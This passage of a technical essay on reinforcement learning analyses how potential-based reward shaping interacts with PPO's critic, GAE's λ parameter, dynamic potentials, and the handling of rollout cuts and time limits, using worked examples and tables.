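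*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) derives the same behaviour for the error of a single critic. It splits the error into eigenvectors of P, which are patterns across states that a transition multiplies by a number μ. In continuous time, each pattern decays as exp(−t(1 − γμ)). Patterns that vary little from one state to the next have μ close to 1 and decay slowly, and a constant has μ = 1. *Eigensubspace of Temporal-Difference Dynamics and How It Improves Value Approximation* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) plots the error for a fixed policy in FrozenLake, a small grid task. The error became nearly constant across states before it went to zero. Both analyses assume that P has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. Since e obeys the same equation as the error, the critic should take longer to absorb a smooth potential,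 such as a distance to the goal, than a jagged one of the same size.

PPO's critic learns faster than TD(0) because its target, Âₜ + U(sₜ), contains many actual rewards. For long rollouts in a task that never ends, the same calculation gives these rates for a constant mismatch, again with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99:

| Critic's target | Factor per update | Updates to halve |
|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 1 − α(1 − γ) | 693 |
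| GAE target, λ = 0.95 | 1 − α(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) | 41 |
| Full return | 1 − α | 6.6 |

Episodes that end speed this up, because the mismatch at a terminal state is always zero and each visit just before the end pulls e towards zero. With γ = 1, as in the two-action example, only this removes a constant mismatch. Starting from equal critics with α = 0.1, ten TD(0) updates of all states in that example reduce the mismatch at r from 1 to 0.35, but the mismatch at s only from 0.5 to 0.37, because the mismatch at r keeps feeding back into s until r has settled.

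These rates hold only while both critics learn from the same transitions. In real training, the mismatch changes the advantages, which change the policies, so the two learners collect different data. By the time the critic fully accounts for the potential, the policies can already have diverged.

### When matching initial values is not enough

Wiewiora's argument needs a table, in which any potential can be added to the initial values. A linear critic computes U(s) = w · x(s), a weighted sum of a fixed list of features x(s). If Φ is itself a weighted sum of those features, a designer can add the right weights at the start, and the equivalence continues through every update. (Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, breaks it, because the two learners have different weights to shrink.)

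If the features cannot represent Φ, no initial weights reproduce the shaping, and training cannot remove the mismatch. An extreme case is a critic that outputs the same number for every state. In a task that never ends, shaping lowers the number that TD(0) converges to by the average of Φ over the states the policy visits. The remaining mismatch in each state s is Φ(s) minus that average.

A neural critic can usually represent Φ, at least approximately, but two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to training. A gradient step on state s also changes the output at other states, and to a first approximation the change at state x is proportional to ∇f(x) · ∇f(s), where f is the network's output and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If a designer trains a network in advance to output V₀ + Φ, where V₀ is the original critic's initial output, its weights differ from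 those of the original critic, and so do its gradients. After one update on the same data, the two outputs no longer differ by exactly Φ.

An experiment by Lyle and colleagues suggests that this difference can be large. They trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then fine-tuned them on a value function, and these networks interpolated badly between the training states. A critic that has to learn −Φ from shaped rewards may have a similar problem. In their Atari experiments, networks that learned from frequent rewards came to generalize less between states than newly initialized ones, while networks that received no reward did not. Shaping turns rare rewards into frequent ones, so it might have the same effect, but Lyle and colleagues did not test it.

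### A fixed offset in the critic

There is a way to get an exact match with any kind of critic. Let the shaped learner's critic be

U(s) = f(s) − Φ(s)

where f is a trainable network that starts with the same weights as the unshaped critic. The code computes Φ with the same function that shapes the rewards and never trains it. The gradient of U with respect to the weights is the gradient of f, so the offset does not affect how the critic generalizes. The first TD errors match, which makes the first gradient steps match, and so on for the rest of training. The match covers the optimizer's internal state and layers that the actor and critic share. Only rounding errors can separate the two runs.

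The code has to apply the offset wherever it uses the critic: in both value terms of the TD error, at the last state of a rollout, and in the critic's loss. If it divides rewards by a number, it must divide the offset by the same number, which must stay constant within the rollout and be the same for both learners.

Setting f = U + Φ also gives an exact version of Wiewiora's result for neural networks. Instead of training a network to start at V₀ + Φ, a designer can add Φ to the output of an ordinary network as a fixed term. The four possible combinations reduce to two distinct learners:

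| Rewards | Critic | Equivalent to an unshaped learner with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | f | f |
| Shaped | f − Φ | f |
| Shaped | f | f + Φ |
| Original | f + Φ | f + Φ |

Under the conditions listed above, adding shaping to PPO without changing its critic is therefore equivalent, sample by sample, to keeping the original rewards and adding Φ to the critic's output.

### A potential that the critic cannot see

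When the critic's input omits information that the potential depends on, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid tasks, two states with different potentials can give the critic the same input, so it cannot learn V − Φ exactly. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might benefit a learner with a restricted state representation, but left the analysis to future work.

The two-action example shows that the effect can go either way. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish l from r and has converged under TD(0) with the 50–50 policy. Without shaping, it assigns 0.9 to l, r and s. The first TD error is then zero for both actions, so a learner with λ = 0 gets no signal about which is better. With the earlier misleading potential (0 at l and 1 at r), the critic assigns 0.4 to all three states. The first TD error is now −0.5 for L and +0.5 for R, so the learner favours the worse action, and training the critic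 further will not correct this.

With a good potential instead, Φ(l) = 1 and Φ(r) = 0.8, the first TD errors become +0.1 for L and −0.1 for R, which are the true advantages. The shaped reward now carries a distinction between l and r that is missing from the critic's input. In this example, the lasting mismatch is Φ minus its average over the states that look the same to the critic. This mismatch helps when Φ ranks those states in the same order as their true values and at roughly the right scale.

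Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe this trade-off in general terms: a smaller view makes the information in Φ more useful but also makes V − Φ harder to learn. They suggest an inability to learn V − Φ as one of two explanations for shaped runs that never learned their task, but they test neither explanation.

A fixed offset would still give an exact match here. The training code already computes Φ from the full map to produce the reward, so it can subtract the same number from the critic's output even though the network never receives the map. Another option is to give Φ to the critic as an extra input, which the critic can learn to subtract and can also use to predict the original value. Khabibullaev and Dandekar list this as an experiment that would separate the effect of the information from the effect of shaping. They cite two studies in which extra information for the critic was useful,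 and a third, by Baisero and Amato, showing that it can bias the estimates when the agent sees only part of the state.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often have no good potential at the start and learn one as training proceeds. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimal policy survives this if each shaping term uses the potentials at the times of the visits:

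F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t' are the times of arrival in s and s'. The learner therefore loses the same amount on leaving a state that it received on entering, up to the discount, and the sum still telescopes. If the code instead recomputes the potential of s on departure, any change in its potential since arrival stays in the return.

Devlin and Kudenko also proved that no initial table reproduces a moving potential. Take a shaped Q-learner and an unshaped one that started with the original potential in its table. The first time they enter a state s' whose potential has changed, their errors differ by

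γ[Φ(s', t') − Φ(s', t₀)]

where t₀ is the start of training. The difference affects only the action just taken, so it can change the ranking of actions in s and hence what the learner explores next. With a single agent, the change in ranking is temporary, provided the usual conditions for convergence hold.

An equivalent result holds for a critic. When the potential changes from Φ to a new function, the mismatch e immediately changes by the same amount, and training has to remove that change. If no state's potential moves by more than m per update, the earlier TD(0) bound implies that the mismatch eventually stays below about m / (α(1 − γ)). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,000m, so even slow drift can sustain a large mismatch. In the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the relationship between adaptation speed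 and learner stability as unresolved.

A critic with the offset avoids the problem if the rewards and the offset use the same version of Φ for the whole batch. The potentials then cancel within each TD error, whatever version the previous batch used.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the learner's own value estimate as the potential. They set Φ = ηV, where V is the current estimate and the number η controls the strength of the shaping. The TD error becomes

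r + ηγV(s') − ηV(s) + γV(s') − V(s) = (1 + η) · [r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s)]

For TD(0), this is the update of an unshaped learner with its learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and its rewards divided by 1 + η. In an actor-critic method, the shaped learner's TD errors are those of an unshaped learner with critic (1 + η)V, which learns from the original rewards at 1 + η times the usual rate. With a tabular critic and TD(0), using the critic as its own potential is therefore equivalent to multiplying its initial values and learning rate by 1 + η.

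Adamczyk and colleagues also analyse learners that store action values. They prove that the estimates converge for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and that the potential approaches η/(1 + η) times the optimal value function. (Their theorem statement omits the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it.) No fixed potential produces the same sequence of updates, because the value estimate changes from one update to the next.

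At γ = 0.99, the proof covers positive values of η only up to about 0.005, but Adamczyk and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 10 in their neural-network experiments on Atari games. The limit is so low because the proof considers updates that completely replace the old estimate. For tabular TD(0) with a fixed policy and a learning rate of 0.1, the effective rate 0.1 × (1 + η) stays at or below 1 for η up to 9, which is enough for convergence. This makes the larger settings less surprising, but it does not guarantee convergence for the neural networks, which learn action values. Adamczyk and colleagues show that the update for such learners contains an additional term that depends on the estimated advantage.

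### Choosing whether to match

With the exact offset, training proceeds as it would without shaping, except that the code must also compute Φ, so the offset is useful mainly as a test. If a shaped run with the offset differs from an unshaped run with the same seed by more than rounding error, the code breaks one of the conditions, for example by giving a terminal state a nonzero potential or by using the wrong discount.

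Shaping can speed up learning only if the critic's initial values don't cancel its effect. With an ordinary critic, the learner starts as if its value estimates were V₀ + Φ. This helps if V₀ + Φ is closer to the true values than V₀ is, particularly in the differences between neighbouring states, and does harm if those differences have the wrong sign. A critic that can represent Φ gradually corrects the errors, so both the benefit and the harm occur mostly early in training.

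A potential is most useful when it contains information the learner would otherwise have to discover. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, build one from records of other agents' behaviour. These records can mislead when the agents reacted to something the records omit. In their example of a walking robot, the stable state has a value of 5.5 and the unstable state 5.0. Estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's records reverse this order, with −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so a potential built on them would penalize the robot for regaining its balance.

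Li, Zhang and Bareinboim instead compute an upper limit on each state's optimal value, assuming the best possible outcome for actions that the demonstrator did not take. They use this limit as the potential for a learner that favours rarely tried actions, and prove a better regret bound than the same learner has without shaping. Their learner stores action values, so the bound does not apply to PPO.

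One can add a potential of this kind, Φ, to the critic's output instead of putting it in the reward. PPO then makes the same updates as it would with shaping, and the logged rewards stay in their original units. Giving Φ to the critic as an input produces a different learner, which can learn from data how much weight to give the potential.

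## Choosing λ when the critic has not absorbed the potential

When people add shaping to PPO without adjusting the critic, the mismatch e starts at Φ and shrinks as the critic trains. Until the mismatch is gone, the effect of shaping depends on λ. With λ = 1, the expected gradient is the same as without shaping, but with a lower λ, the mismatch pushes the policy towards some actions and away from others.

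### The difference formula

Substituting U = V − Φ + e into the shaped TD error cancels the potential and leaves

δ'ₜ = δₜ + γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ)

This is the unshaped TD error plus a shaping term built from e instead of Φ. In the GAE sum, e(sₜ₊₁) appears with weight γ from step t and −γλ from step t + 1, which leaves γ(1 − λ). Each later state has the same weight multiplied by another factor of γλ, so

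Â'ₜ − Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) · [e(sₜ₊₁) + γλ e(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)² e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

The sum in brackets runs to the end of the episode, where e is zero. (A rollout that stops earlier adds one more term at the cut.)

The term −e(sₜ) depends only on the current state, so it is a baseline and does not change the expected gradient. The bracketed mismatches come from states the agent reaches after choosing aₜ. If the action influences which states those are, their contribution biases the gradient.

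Schulman and colleagues, in the GAE paper, define precisely what it means for an estimator to add no bias. They call Âₜ "γ-just" if using it in place of the true advantage gives the same expected gradient:

E[Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = E[Aπ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

With λ = 1, the bracketed sum has weight zero and GAE is γ-just for any critic, although a γ-just estimator can still be wrong on every sample. With λ = 0, the difference is γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ), which is a complete one-step shaping term. If e still equals Φ, the learner then acts on the shaping reward with no later correction.

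*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a single learner, where e is the gap between the critic and the policy's true value. It also removes the state-only term, and the remaining weight, γ(1 − λ)[1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …], appears in its convergence bound. At λ = 1 this weight is zero, and the condition on how fast the critic must learn relative to the policy disappears. In a two-step test task, the bias from the critic vanished at λ = 1, as predicted, but errors from finite batches and clipping remained. The theorem assumes that the critic is trained on full returns and that advantages are not normalized.

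The unshaped critic V usually has its own error, V − Vπ, so the shaped learner's total error is V + e − Vπ. The shaped learner's advantages are not always more biased than the unshaped learner's, because e can offset part of the error in V.

### How large the bias can be

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight on the next state's mismatch is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The weights on all future mismatches add up to 0.0495 / (1 − 0.9405) = 0.83, spread over roughly 1 / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 17 steps. Other values of λ give:

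| λ | Weight on the next state | Total weight on future states | Approximate span in steps | Shift from a constant mismatch c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | −0.01c |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.98 | 2 | −0.02c |
| 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 9 | −0.09c |
| 0.95 | 0.0495 | 0.83 | 17 | −0.17c |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 50 | −0.50c |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −c |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.95 barely reduces the total weight and mainly spreads it over more states, which helps when the mismatch is confined to a few of them. With λ = 0.95, if an action raises the mismatch by 1 in the next state only, its advantage rises by 0.05. If the mismatch stays higher for 17 states, the advantage rises by 0.54, and for 50 states by 0.79. Setting λ = 0.95 therefore does least to suppress smooth potentials, which are also the ones the critic is slowest to absorb.

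A constant mismatch c is harmless in a task that never ends, because it shifts every estimate by the same amount, −0.17c. It matters when episodes end, because the mismatch at the terminal state is zero. The estimate for an action that ends the episode then shifts by −c, while the estimate for one that leads to a long continuation shifts by only −0.17c. If the potential is positive everywhere except at the end, an unadjusted critic at first biases the policy towards staying alive. If the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to a goal, the bias is towards ending the episode, even by failing.

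Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, prove two lemmas about adding any bonus b to the rewards before computing GAE. The first holds the critic fixed. The bonus then raises Âₜ by

bₜ + γλ bₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² bₜ₊₂ + …

so each bonus also enters the advantages of earlier steps, with a total weight that approaches 1/(1 − γλ), or about 17 at the settings above. If b is the shaping term F, this sum reproduces the difference formula with e = Φ, which is the situation just after someone adds shaping to an unchanged critic. Most of the 17 then cancels, because arriving in a state earns its potential and leaving it costs the same potential. Raising the potential of a single state by 1 adds a total of at most 0.83 to the advantages of the steps before it.

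The other lemma covers a critic that has drifted. If each state's value has changed by at most ε, each advantage changes by at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γλ), which is 33ε here. This bound is loose because it adds the worst case for each TD error separately. In the difference formula, neighbouring errors partly cancel, which lowers the bound to 1.83ε. Of that, ε comes from the baseline, which does not bias the gradient, so at most 0.83ε can contribute to bias.

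### Why λ must exceed 5/6 in the two-action example

In the two-action example, L is better than R by 0.2, but the misleading potential is higher at r than at l. GAE adds λ times the second TD error to the first. Applied to the TD errors already worked out for untrained critics, this gives the following estimates for the first step:

| Learner and critic | L | R | L minus R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped, V = 0 | λ | 0.8λ | 0.2λ |
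| Shaped, U = 0 | λ − 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.2λ | 1.2λ − 1 |
| Shaped, U = −Φ | λ | 0.8λ | 0.2λ |

Without shaping, the expected update favors L, the correct action, at every λ above zero. With shaping and a zero critic, it favors L only when 1.2λ > 1, or λ > 5/6. At λ = 0.8 it therefore favors R. At λ = 0.95 it favors L, but the gap between the two actions is 0.14 instead of 0.19, so the policy learns more slowly. With shaping and the shifted critic U = −Φ, the estimates match those of the unshaped learner at every λ.

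The threshold for λ depends on the scale of the potential. If Φ(r) exceeds Φ(l) by D, the shaped learner prefers L when 0.2λ > (1 − λ)D. At λ = 0.95, this holds for D below 3.8, which is 19 times the true gap between the actions. Multiplying the potential by ten raises D from 1 to 10, and λ must then exceed 0.98.

Training the critics lowers the minimum λ. Suppose the policy stays fixed and both critics learn by TD(0) with a learning rate of 0.1, updating every state each time. The minimum λ falls from 0.83 to 0.72 after 5 updates and to 0.52 after 10. After 18 updates, the learner prefers L even at λ = 0.

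A critic that cannot distinguish l from r never reaches this point. The gap between the two estimates stays at 1.2λ − 1 whatever single value the critic assigns to both states, so the threshold for λ remains 5/6 throughout training, under any policy. Potential-based shaping leaves L optimal in this task, but a learner with λ = 0.8 still converges to R.

### GAE as reward shaping with a steeper discount

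The difference formula is simple to interpret because GAE sums rewards shaped with the critic, using the steeper discount γλ. To explain why this is useful, Schulman and colleagues define an action's response at a delay of k steps as the expected reward k steps later given the state and the action, minus the expected reward given the state alone. Summing the responses with weights γᵏ gives the advantage. Shaping moves the response between time steps without changing this total. If the potential is exactly Vπ, the entire response is immediate and later shaped rewards contribute only noise, which a steeper discount reduces without losing any of the response.

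The two-action example shows all three possibilities for action L under the 50–50 policy:

| Potential | Immediate response | Response one step later | Total with λ = 1 | Total with general λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1λ |
| Misleading Φ | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6λ − 0.5 |
| True value Vπ | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With the misleading potential, L has a large immediate penalty and a larger delayed benefit. Discounting the benefit by λ makes the total negative when λ is below 5/6.

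The shaped learner acts like an unshaped one with critic Ψ = V + e, so the potential in its TD errors is Ψ. Each of these shaping terms splits into two parts:

γΨ(s') − Ψ(s) = [γλΨ(s') − Ψ(s)] + γ(1 − λ)Ψ(s')

The part in brackets is a proper shaping term for the discount γλ, so it telescopes to −Ψ(sₜ), which acts as a baseline. The rest is a bonus for arriving in s' that no later step cancels. Apart from the baseline, GAE therefore measures the return in a different task, with rewards r + γ(1 − λ)Ψ(s') and discount γλ.

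At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this task has an effective horizon of about 17 steps instead of 100. Suppose the potential rises when the agent enters a dead end and falls again 50 steps later. GAE gives the fall a weight of 0.9405⁵⁰, about 0.05, when evaluating the decision to enter. Exact cancellation requires the weight it would have in the full return, which is 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61.

### When the bias is useful

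The bias is an error if the aim is to reproduce unshaped training, but people usually add a potential to speed up learning. In its appendix, *PROMPTMINER* (Li et al.) calls leaving the critic unshifted "intentional partial shaping" and argues that this aligns advantages with progress early in training. That is true only if the potential ranks the next states correctly. Scale also matters, because the paper's potential is a similarity score multiplied by 10, while the reward for the finished prompt cannot exceed 1. The training curves show faster convergence with shaping, but the paper does not compare shifted and unshifted critics.

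Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the same kind of bias on purpose. Their method, HuRL, takes a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state, and trains the agent on the reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s') with the discount λγ. GAE implicitly uses the same task, with Ψ in place of h. A smaller λ shortens the horizon and makes the problem easier, but it also makes the solution depend more on h.

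Cheng and colleagues split a policy's shortfall from the optimum into regret, which measures how far the policy is from solving the modified task, and bias, which comes from solving the modified task instead of the original. The bias is zero at every λ if the heuristic h is the optimal value function, and adding a constant to h changes neither quantity. A heuristic causes bias when it is too low along the optimal policy's path or too high in states the learner visits.

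The misleading potential in the two-action example makes both mistakes: it understates the value of l by 1 and overstates the value of r by 0.2. Lowering Φ(r) to its true value of 0.8 only reduces the threshold on λ from 0.83 to 0.80. Raising Φ(l) to its true value of 1 instead makes the learner prefer L at every λ above zero.

How a heuristic orders states matters more than how good the policy behind it is. Cheng and colleagues showed this on a chain of ten states. They took one heuristic from the values of a random policy and another from those of a short-sighted policy, which collected more reward from the starting state. The random policy's values rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the optimal values, and with λ at 0.5, HuRL found the optimal policy using them but not using the short-sighted policy's values.

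Pham and colleagues provide a way to check whether a bonus will help. For small, idealized policy updates, they prove that adding f(s, a) to the advantages improves the return, to first order, in proportion to the average of f(s, a) · Aπ(s, a). For a critic mismatch, f is the expected contribution of the future mismatches. The bias therefore helps when actions with higher true advantages also tend to lead to states with higher e. In the two-action example with e = Φ, the average is −0.05(1 − λ) for the misleading potential. For a potential equal to the true values at l and r, it is +0.01(1 − λ). (Doubling every advantage would also pass this test, so a positive result may only mean that the step is larger.)

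In their experiments, the result depended strongly on the quality of the bonus, which rewards actions that are common in the agent's best past episodes. In one ten-step task, the first action decided success and later actions left a recognizable trace of it. After 20 updates, the success rate was 86% without the bonus and 98% with it. When they corrupted 75% of the ranking used to pick the best episodes, the success rate with the bonus fell to 5%. Across 1,000 randomized tasks, the bonus raised success by 13 percentage points with correct rankings and lowered it by 6 with reversed ones.

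This bonus is not potential-based, so it changes the true advantages, and a better critic does not remove its effect. Pham and colleagues instead reduce the bonus to zero on a schedule. A mismatch from potential-based shaping needs no schedule if the critic can represent V − Φ.

Cheng and colleagues also compared HuRL with ordinary potential-based shaping on simulated robots, using 30 random seeds. They used soft actor-critic as the base learner, which learns action values and does not use GAE. Potential-based shaping did worse than the original reward, while HuRL learned faster. They suggest that shaping did worse because it changed the scale of the rewards, to which soft actor-critic is sensitive, and did not shorten the learner's horizon. On the Hopper robot, the best λ was about 0.95, and performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of zero didn't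 help, so the benefit also required an informative heuristic. These results support using a good potential over a short horizon, but they don't show how much an unadjusted PPO critic gains from this before its mismatch fades.

### Setting λ in practice

The two aims call for opposite schedules. If the aim is to stay close to unshaped training, λ should start near 1, while the mismatch is large, and fall once the critic has absorbed the potential. If the aim is to use the potential as guidance, λ should start low and rise later, as in HuRL, which raises λ towards 1 because its heuristic never changes. An ordinary PPO critic absorbs the potential during training, so the guidance fades even at a fixed λ.

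Setting λ to 1 makes the advantage estimates noisy because they use full returns. In the original GAE experiments, Schulman and colleagues found the bias at λ = 0 too large to be practical. They got the fastest learning on a pole-balancing task with λ between 0.92 and 0.98, and the best results on a walking biped with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. A robot learning to stand up did about equally well at 0.96 and 1. These experiments had no added potential. A large potential increases the bias at any λ below 1 until the critic absorbs it, so the best λ early in a shaped run is probably higher than in these experiments.

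The best λ also depends on how much data each update uses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure how closely an estimated gradient points in the direction of the true one. For a batch of B trajectories, they approximate the expected cosine of the angle between the two as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures the noise and c is the cosine for the average estimate. More data shrinks ν/B, but the result cannot exceed c, and bias from the critic lowers c. In the two-action example, the policy has one parameter, so c is either 1 or −1. With a zero critic and λ below 5/6, a larger batch only makes the learner more certain to move in the wrong direction.

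Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs on control tasks, mathematics problems and computer-terminal tasks. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each trajectory's reward with the average for the same starting point. They set PPO's λ from the episode length H, using λ = 1 − 1/(αH), so a larger α means less reliance on the critic. On mathematics, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at batches of about 1,000 trajectories and above, but only tied with PPO at α = 0.5 and 1.5. On a 200-step running task, PPO with α = 0.5 and 1.5 still led GRPO at batches of 65,536 trajectories, but PPO with α = 0.1 lost its lead at 256 and above. The runs used no reward shaping, but the results fit the idea that relying heavily on an imperfect critic limits the gains from larger batches.

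The length-based rule also limits how much of a shaping mismatch reaches the policy. Without discounting, the total weight on future mismatches at the first step of an episode is 1 − λᴴ⁻¹. For long episodes, this weight is nearly 1 at α = 0.1, about 0.86 at α = 0.5 and about 0.49 at α = 1.5. A fixed λ of 0.95 gives 0.99 for a 100-step episode and essentially 1 for longer ones.

Wei and colleagues use separate values of λ for the policy and the critic, and train the critic on full returns. This suits shaped rewards, because the critic absorbs the potential fastest when trained on full returns, and the policy can still use a lower λ to reduce noise. In their mathematics runs, they also train the critic before the first policy update. If this were done with shaped returns, the critic would absorb most of the potential in advance. The shaped gradient would then be close to the unshaped one at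 any λ, but most of the early guidance from shaping would be lost.

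## Rollouts cut short, time limits and terminal states

With λ = 1, a critic that has not learned to account for the potential adds no bias if every episode runs to its end. PPO's rollouts usually stop earlier and bootstrap from the critic's value for the last state, so any error in that value from not accounting for the potential enters the advantage estimates, whatever λ is.

### How a cut changes the advantage estimate

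An estimate that uses n actual rewards before it bootstraps has the form

Âₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

Shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(sₜ) to the discounted rewards. Replacing V with U = V − Φ + e removes these two potentials and leaves only the mismatches:

Â'ₜ − Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + γⁿe(sₜ₊ₙ)

The term −e(sₜ) is a baseline. The other term depends on the agent's state n steps later, which aₜ can affect, so it can bias the gradient. It is zero if the episode has ended by then or the critic has absorbed the potential at sₜ₊ₙ.

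If the rollout in the two-action example stops after one step and both critics are at zero, the unshaped learner estimates an advantage of 0 for both actions, while the shaped learner estimates −0.5 for L and +0.5 for R. Changing λ has no effect, because the rollout contains only one TD error. In a complete episode, any λ above 5/6 gives the −1 on leaving r enough weight to reverse the preference for R. Here the −1 falls in the next rollout, so it lowers the estimate for the only action available in r and is not counted in the estimates for the actions in s. The shaped learner therefore favours R until its critic's value for l exceeds its value for r by more than 1, as it would at λ = 0 in a complete episode.

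For GAE, let s_T be the last state of the rollout and n = T − t the number of steps left. The difference is

Â'ₜ − Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) · [e(sₜ₊₁) + γλ e(sₜ₊₂) + … + (γλ)ⁿ⁻¹e(s_T)] + (γλ)ⁿe(s_T)

The final term is the effect of the cut. In a longer rollout, the next TD error would subtract e(s_T) with exactly this weight. Adding up both terms that contain e(s_T) gives the last state a total weight of γⁿλⁿ⁻¹. For a 128-step rollout with γ = 0.99, the weights are:

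| Steps left before the cut | Weight on e(s_T), λ = 1 | Weight on e(s_T), λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.0004 |
| Average over the rollout | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The mismatch at the cut affects nearby steps most, partly because the weight is largest there and partly because a recent action has more influence on s_T. In many tasks, one action hardly affects the state 128 steps later, so at the start of the rollout the mismatch adds mostly noise.

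The best λ depends on where the mismatch is. If it is only in the last state, it has little effect on most of the rollout at λ = 0.95. If an action raises the mismatch by 1 in every later state up to the cut, the total effect 128 steps before the cut is 0.83 at λ = 0.95 and 0.28 at λ = 1. Raising λ still reduces the bias from a lasting mismatch, but no longer removes it.

Longer rollouts reduce the problem, because the weights on e(s_T) add up to at most 99 at λ = 1 and about 17 at λ = 0.95, however long the rollout. With 2,048 steps, the average weight falls to 0.05 at λ = 1 and 0.008 at λ = 0.95.

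Cutting rollouts short also slows the critic's learning, because its targets then include its own value for s_T. With 128-step rollouts and λ = 1, a constant mismatch takes about 15 updates to halve, compared with 6.6 without cuts. At λ = 0.95, it takes 47 instead of 41. These figures assume a learning rate of 0.1 and that each state is equally likely to appear anywhere in the rollout. A critic with the fixed offset, f − Φ, has no mismatch at any state, including s_T, so cuts don't affect the match.

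### Terminations, time limits and rollout boundaries

The formulas above assume that the code handles the last state correctly, and the right treatment depends on why the rollout or episode stopped. With a correctly shifted critic, the shaped learner's last TD error is

r + γ[Φ(s_T) + U(s_T)] − V(s_T₋₁)

It matches the unshaped one if Φ(s_T) + U(s_T) equals the value that the unshaped learner assigns to s_T. This gives the following rules:

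| Why the data stop | Unshaped value of s_T | Potential of s_T | Shaped critic's value of s_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A time limit that exists only for training | V(s_T) | Φ(s_T) | V(s_T) − Φ(s_T) |
| The rollout is full but the episode continues | V(s_T) | Φ(s_T) | V(s_T) − Φ(s_T) |

When a rollout is full, the next one starts from s_T, and its first shaping term subtracts Φ(s_T). At a time limit, the environment resets and no later step subtracts Φ(s_T), so only the critic can subtract it. The code has to compute both Φ and U for the last state the agent reached before the reset, not for the first state of the new episode.

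Some time limits are part of the task, as in a game that lasts a fixed number of minutes. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the end is then a real termination and that the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Without it, the same state has different values early and late in the episode, and the critic learns an inaccurate average of them. When shaping with a potential, the rule in the first row of the table applies to such a limit.

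Pardo and colleagues illustrate the options on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move costs 1 point, and episodes last three steps. A Q-learner that treated the time limit as termination and did not receive the remaining time as an input always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. Given the remaining time, it stayed in place when it could reach neither goal. When it bootstrapped at the limit, it learned to head for the 50-point goal, the best policy if there is no time limit.

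*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* modifies PPO to bootstrap at time limits, which the standard benchmark environments had treated as ordinary terminations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. These experiments used no shaping, so they show that the handling of time limits matters even without a potential.

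### Two common mistakes

Each of the following mistakes breaks the match even if the shaped critic is exactly V − Φ.

If the code keeps the potential but treats the cut as an ending, the last TD error is r + γΦ(s_T) − V(s_T₋₁). This is γΦ(s_T) higher than for an unshaped learner that also treats the cut as an ending, so the agent receives a bonus for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

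If the code sets the potential to zero at a time limit but still bootstraps, the last TD error is r + γ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] − V(s_T₋₁), which is γΦ(s_T) lower than for an unshaped learner that bootstraps. This mismatch can happen when the code that computes the shaping reward zeroes the potential at every reset, while another part of the code correctly bootstraps at time limits.

The table below applies each combination to the two-action example, with the rollout cut after one step. The critic holds the true values under the 50–50 policy: V(s) = 0.9, V(l) = 1 and V(r) = 0.8.

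| Potential at the cut | Bootstraps? | Shaped estimate, L | Shaped estimate, R | Unshaped estimates, L and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Kept | No | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 and −0.9 |
| Zero | Yes | +0.1 | −1.1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Zero | No | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 and −0.9 |

Keeping the potential without bootstrapping makes R look better by 1. Setting it to zero while bootstrapping makes L look better by 1.2 instead of 0.2. This second error favours the correct action only because the potential is misleading. With a potential equal to the true values at l and r, the same mistake gives both actions the same estimate, −0.9.

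In the last row, the shaped and unshaped learners match, but neither can tell the actions apart, because both ignore everything after the cut.

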